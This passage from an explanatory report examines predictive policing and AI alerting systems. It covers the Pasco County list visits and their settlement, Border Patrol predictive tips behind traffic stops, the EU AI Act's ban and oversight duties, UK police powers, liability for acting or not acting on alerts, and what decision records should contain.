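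Wilkinson cited a review in which 20 of 25 tests of hot-spot policing found significant reductions in crime, but hot-spot policing doesn't need an algorithm, and the Shreveport trial found no clear advantage from adding one. Thacker's concern about feedback is strongest for offences that police themselves discover. Neither argument justifies treating a passer-by in a forecast area as a suspect. In the Los Angeles trial, about one box in 100 had a crime during a shift, so the chance that any particular person walking through was committing a crime was far lower.

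### Visits to people on a list

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a simple algorithm to list people it predicted would commit crimes. Deputies then repeatedly visited the homes of the people listed, many of whom were under 18. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) reports that the deputies looked for reasons to issue citations, including long grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets. One deputy wrote that the goal was "to get them to move away or go to prison".

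One person on the list and three parents of listed children sued, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represented them. In December 2024, just before the trial, the sheriff's office agreed to pay $105,000, as FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* reports, and promised never to resume the programme. Wilson, who works for the institute, reports that the office admitted three constitutional violations:

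- Under the Fourth Amendment, deputies may knock on a door as any member of the public may, but these visits went beyond that.
- Under the First Amendment, the visits interfered with family relationships.
- Under the Fourteenth Amendment, they interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty without due process.

The office also told Reason that it would never apologise for keeping the community safe (*Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit*, 2024).

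The settlement doesn't bind other police forces, and the admissions concern the visits rather than the existence of a list. Using a similar list to offer voluntary help would raise different legal questions. Secrecy made the programme harder to challenge. Southern Legal Counsel, which brought a separate case, reports that a Florida appeal court found the office had broken state law by refusing to release documents about the programme.

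### Predictions behind a traffic stop

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse financial and other data, then ask local police to stop drivers who aren't suspected of any specific crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* says that 404 Media identified teams in the Spokane and Laredo sectors, and that the agency wouldn't say whether there are others.

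The story became public through the prosecution of Kyle Olson. A Montana highway patrol sergeant stopped him in May, officially for an obstructed number plate. According to a Border Patrol document that Olson received during the case, an agent had seen financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Prosecutors charged Olson with drunk or drugged driving and later with intending to distribute marijuana found in his vehicle.

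Techdirt's *Predictive policing*, a hostile commentary, describes an algorithm that flags transactions, but the passages it quotes from 404 Media describe an agent reviewing databases, so it isn't clear how much of the prediction came from software. One prosecution also can't show how often the tips are right, because drivers whom police stop and release may never learn why they were stopped.

In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an officer who sees a traffic offence may stop the car whatever the officer's real motive. An unexplained prediction can therefore lead to a lawful stop. If a car's number plate really is obstructed, for example, that offence justifies the stop and nobody has to defend the prediction. But under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), police need reasonable suspicion to prolong a traffic stop beyond its original purpose to investigate something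 else.

The arrangement also prevents courts from checking the predictions. Presenting the number plate as the start of an investigation that began with a secret tip is called *parallel construction*. Tau and Burke cite former officials who say Border Patrol tried to keep its licence-plate programme out of police reports and proposed dropping charges to protect details of its cameras. If the cases that would expose the method never reach a judge, its error rate stays unknown.

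New rules could require disclosure, but Watford (2026) reports in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that state legislatures and police departments are still working out how officers may use AI.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates the software as well as the police action. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

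The ban covers systems that rely "solely" on personal profiles, so it could apply to a list like Pasco County's if the list used no other evidence. The Act treats systems that also use other evidence as *high-risk*, meaning lawful but subject to extra duties. Most place-based forecasting is outside the ban because it ranks streets rather than people, but the ban could apply if police used the ranking to score residents.

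High-risk systems also include AI safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. Two articles matter most to people who act on their alerts or live with the results:

- Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for over-reliance, disregard its output and stop it. The measures should fit the risk and the setting, which matters when a gas valve has to close in two seconds.
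- Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Critical-infrastructure systems are excluded, and other laws can limit the right.

Article 86 therefore gives no right to an explanation to a household that has to leave home because of an AI gas alarm. It may give one to a person whom police investigate because of a high-risk profiling system, but an explanation of the system's role may not show why it produced a particular score. Article 14 is also weak in practice, since the experiments on AI advice suggest that people with the power to overrule a system often use that power badly.

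The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including policing and infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

### The United Kingdom

The EU ban doesn't bind British police, whose use of prediction is subject mainly to ordinary policing, equality and data-protection law. In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets officers search a person or vehicle if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that they will find stolen or prohibited articles. A high crime score for the street wouldn't normally be enough to justify a search.

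Two other police powers do not require suspicion of a particular person. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a uniformed officer can require any driver to stop, although searching the car requires separate grounds. Section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets a senior officer authorise searches in a defined area for a limited time if the officer reasonably believes that serious violence may happen there. A place-based forecast could contribute to that belief and so affect passers-by more directly than the *Curry* majority would allow.

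In *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful. Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the force hadn't done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. A force that buys crime-prediction software would be wise to check it for the same biases before using it.

The government is expanding police use of AI. RUSI's *Police.AI*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, describes a new National Centre for AI in Policing, also called Police.AI. A planned National Police Service will combine procurement, data and technology policy, which could spread tools across the country faster. Central purchasing could also make it easier to test a system once and publish its error rates, but creating the centre doesn't change the grounds an officer needs for a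 search.

### Liability for acting and for not acting

Acting on a false alert can lead to a claim from the person it harmed. Gizmodo describes a Florida man who spent 83 days in jail and lost his job and car after police relied on a wrong facial-recognition match. In the United States, such claims are hard to win against individual officers, who usually have immunity unless they broke clearly established law.

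Police are less often liable for ignoring a true alert. Under *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Constitution generally gives people no right to state protection from private violence. But in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. An area flagged on a crime map would rarely meet that test, but a credible alert that a gunman is looking for a named person might.

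Companies that run pumps, pipelines or railways face more risk from doing nothing. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is careless not to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. This is essentially the cost-loss rule, so ignoring an alert that passes the rule would look careless. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and also consider industry practice and safety regulations. But following industry practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tug owners responsible after their tugs missed storm warnings because they had no working radios, even though radios weren't yet standard equipment.

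The maker of an alerting system may share liability. New EU product-liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so someone injured by a defective system can claim against its maker without proving negligence.

If staff don't act on an alert, a note that its calibrated probability was 0.2%, below the agreed threshold, is a defence. Keeping a log can seem legally risky because it proves that staff knew about the alert, but an alert with no recorded response looks like neglect.

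### What the record must contain

A reviewer has to be able to reconstruct what the person knew at the moment of decision. In *Rickmon*, a later caller had reported five cars heading north, but the dispatcher never passed this on to Ellefritz, so the judges said it couldn't help justify the stop. A record that allows this kind of review needs the entries in the operator's log, from the alert and its past precision to the outcome, and also:

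- where each fact the person relied on came from, and when it arrived
- for a stop, the facts that pointed to this person rather than to the area
- the real starting point, including any tip behind a traffic stop
- who made the decision, under what legal power or company rule, and which milder actions they considered
- when the action began and ended, with fresh grounds for each extension, such as moving from a traffic check to a search
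- if nobody acted, the reason and the time of the next check

The same record should exist for stops and inspections that find nothing, so that a court can see how often the alerts were wrong.
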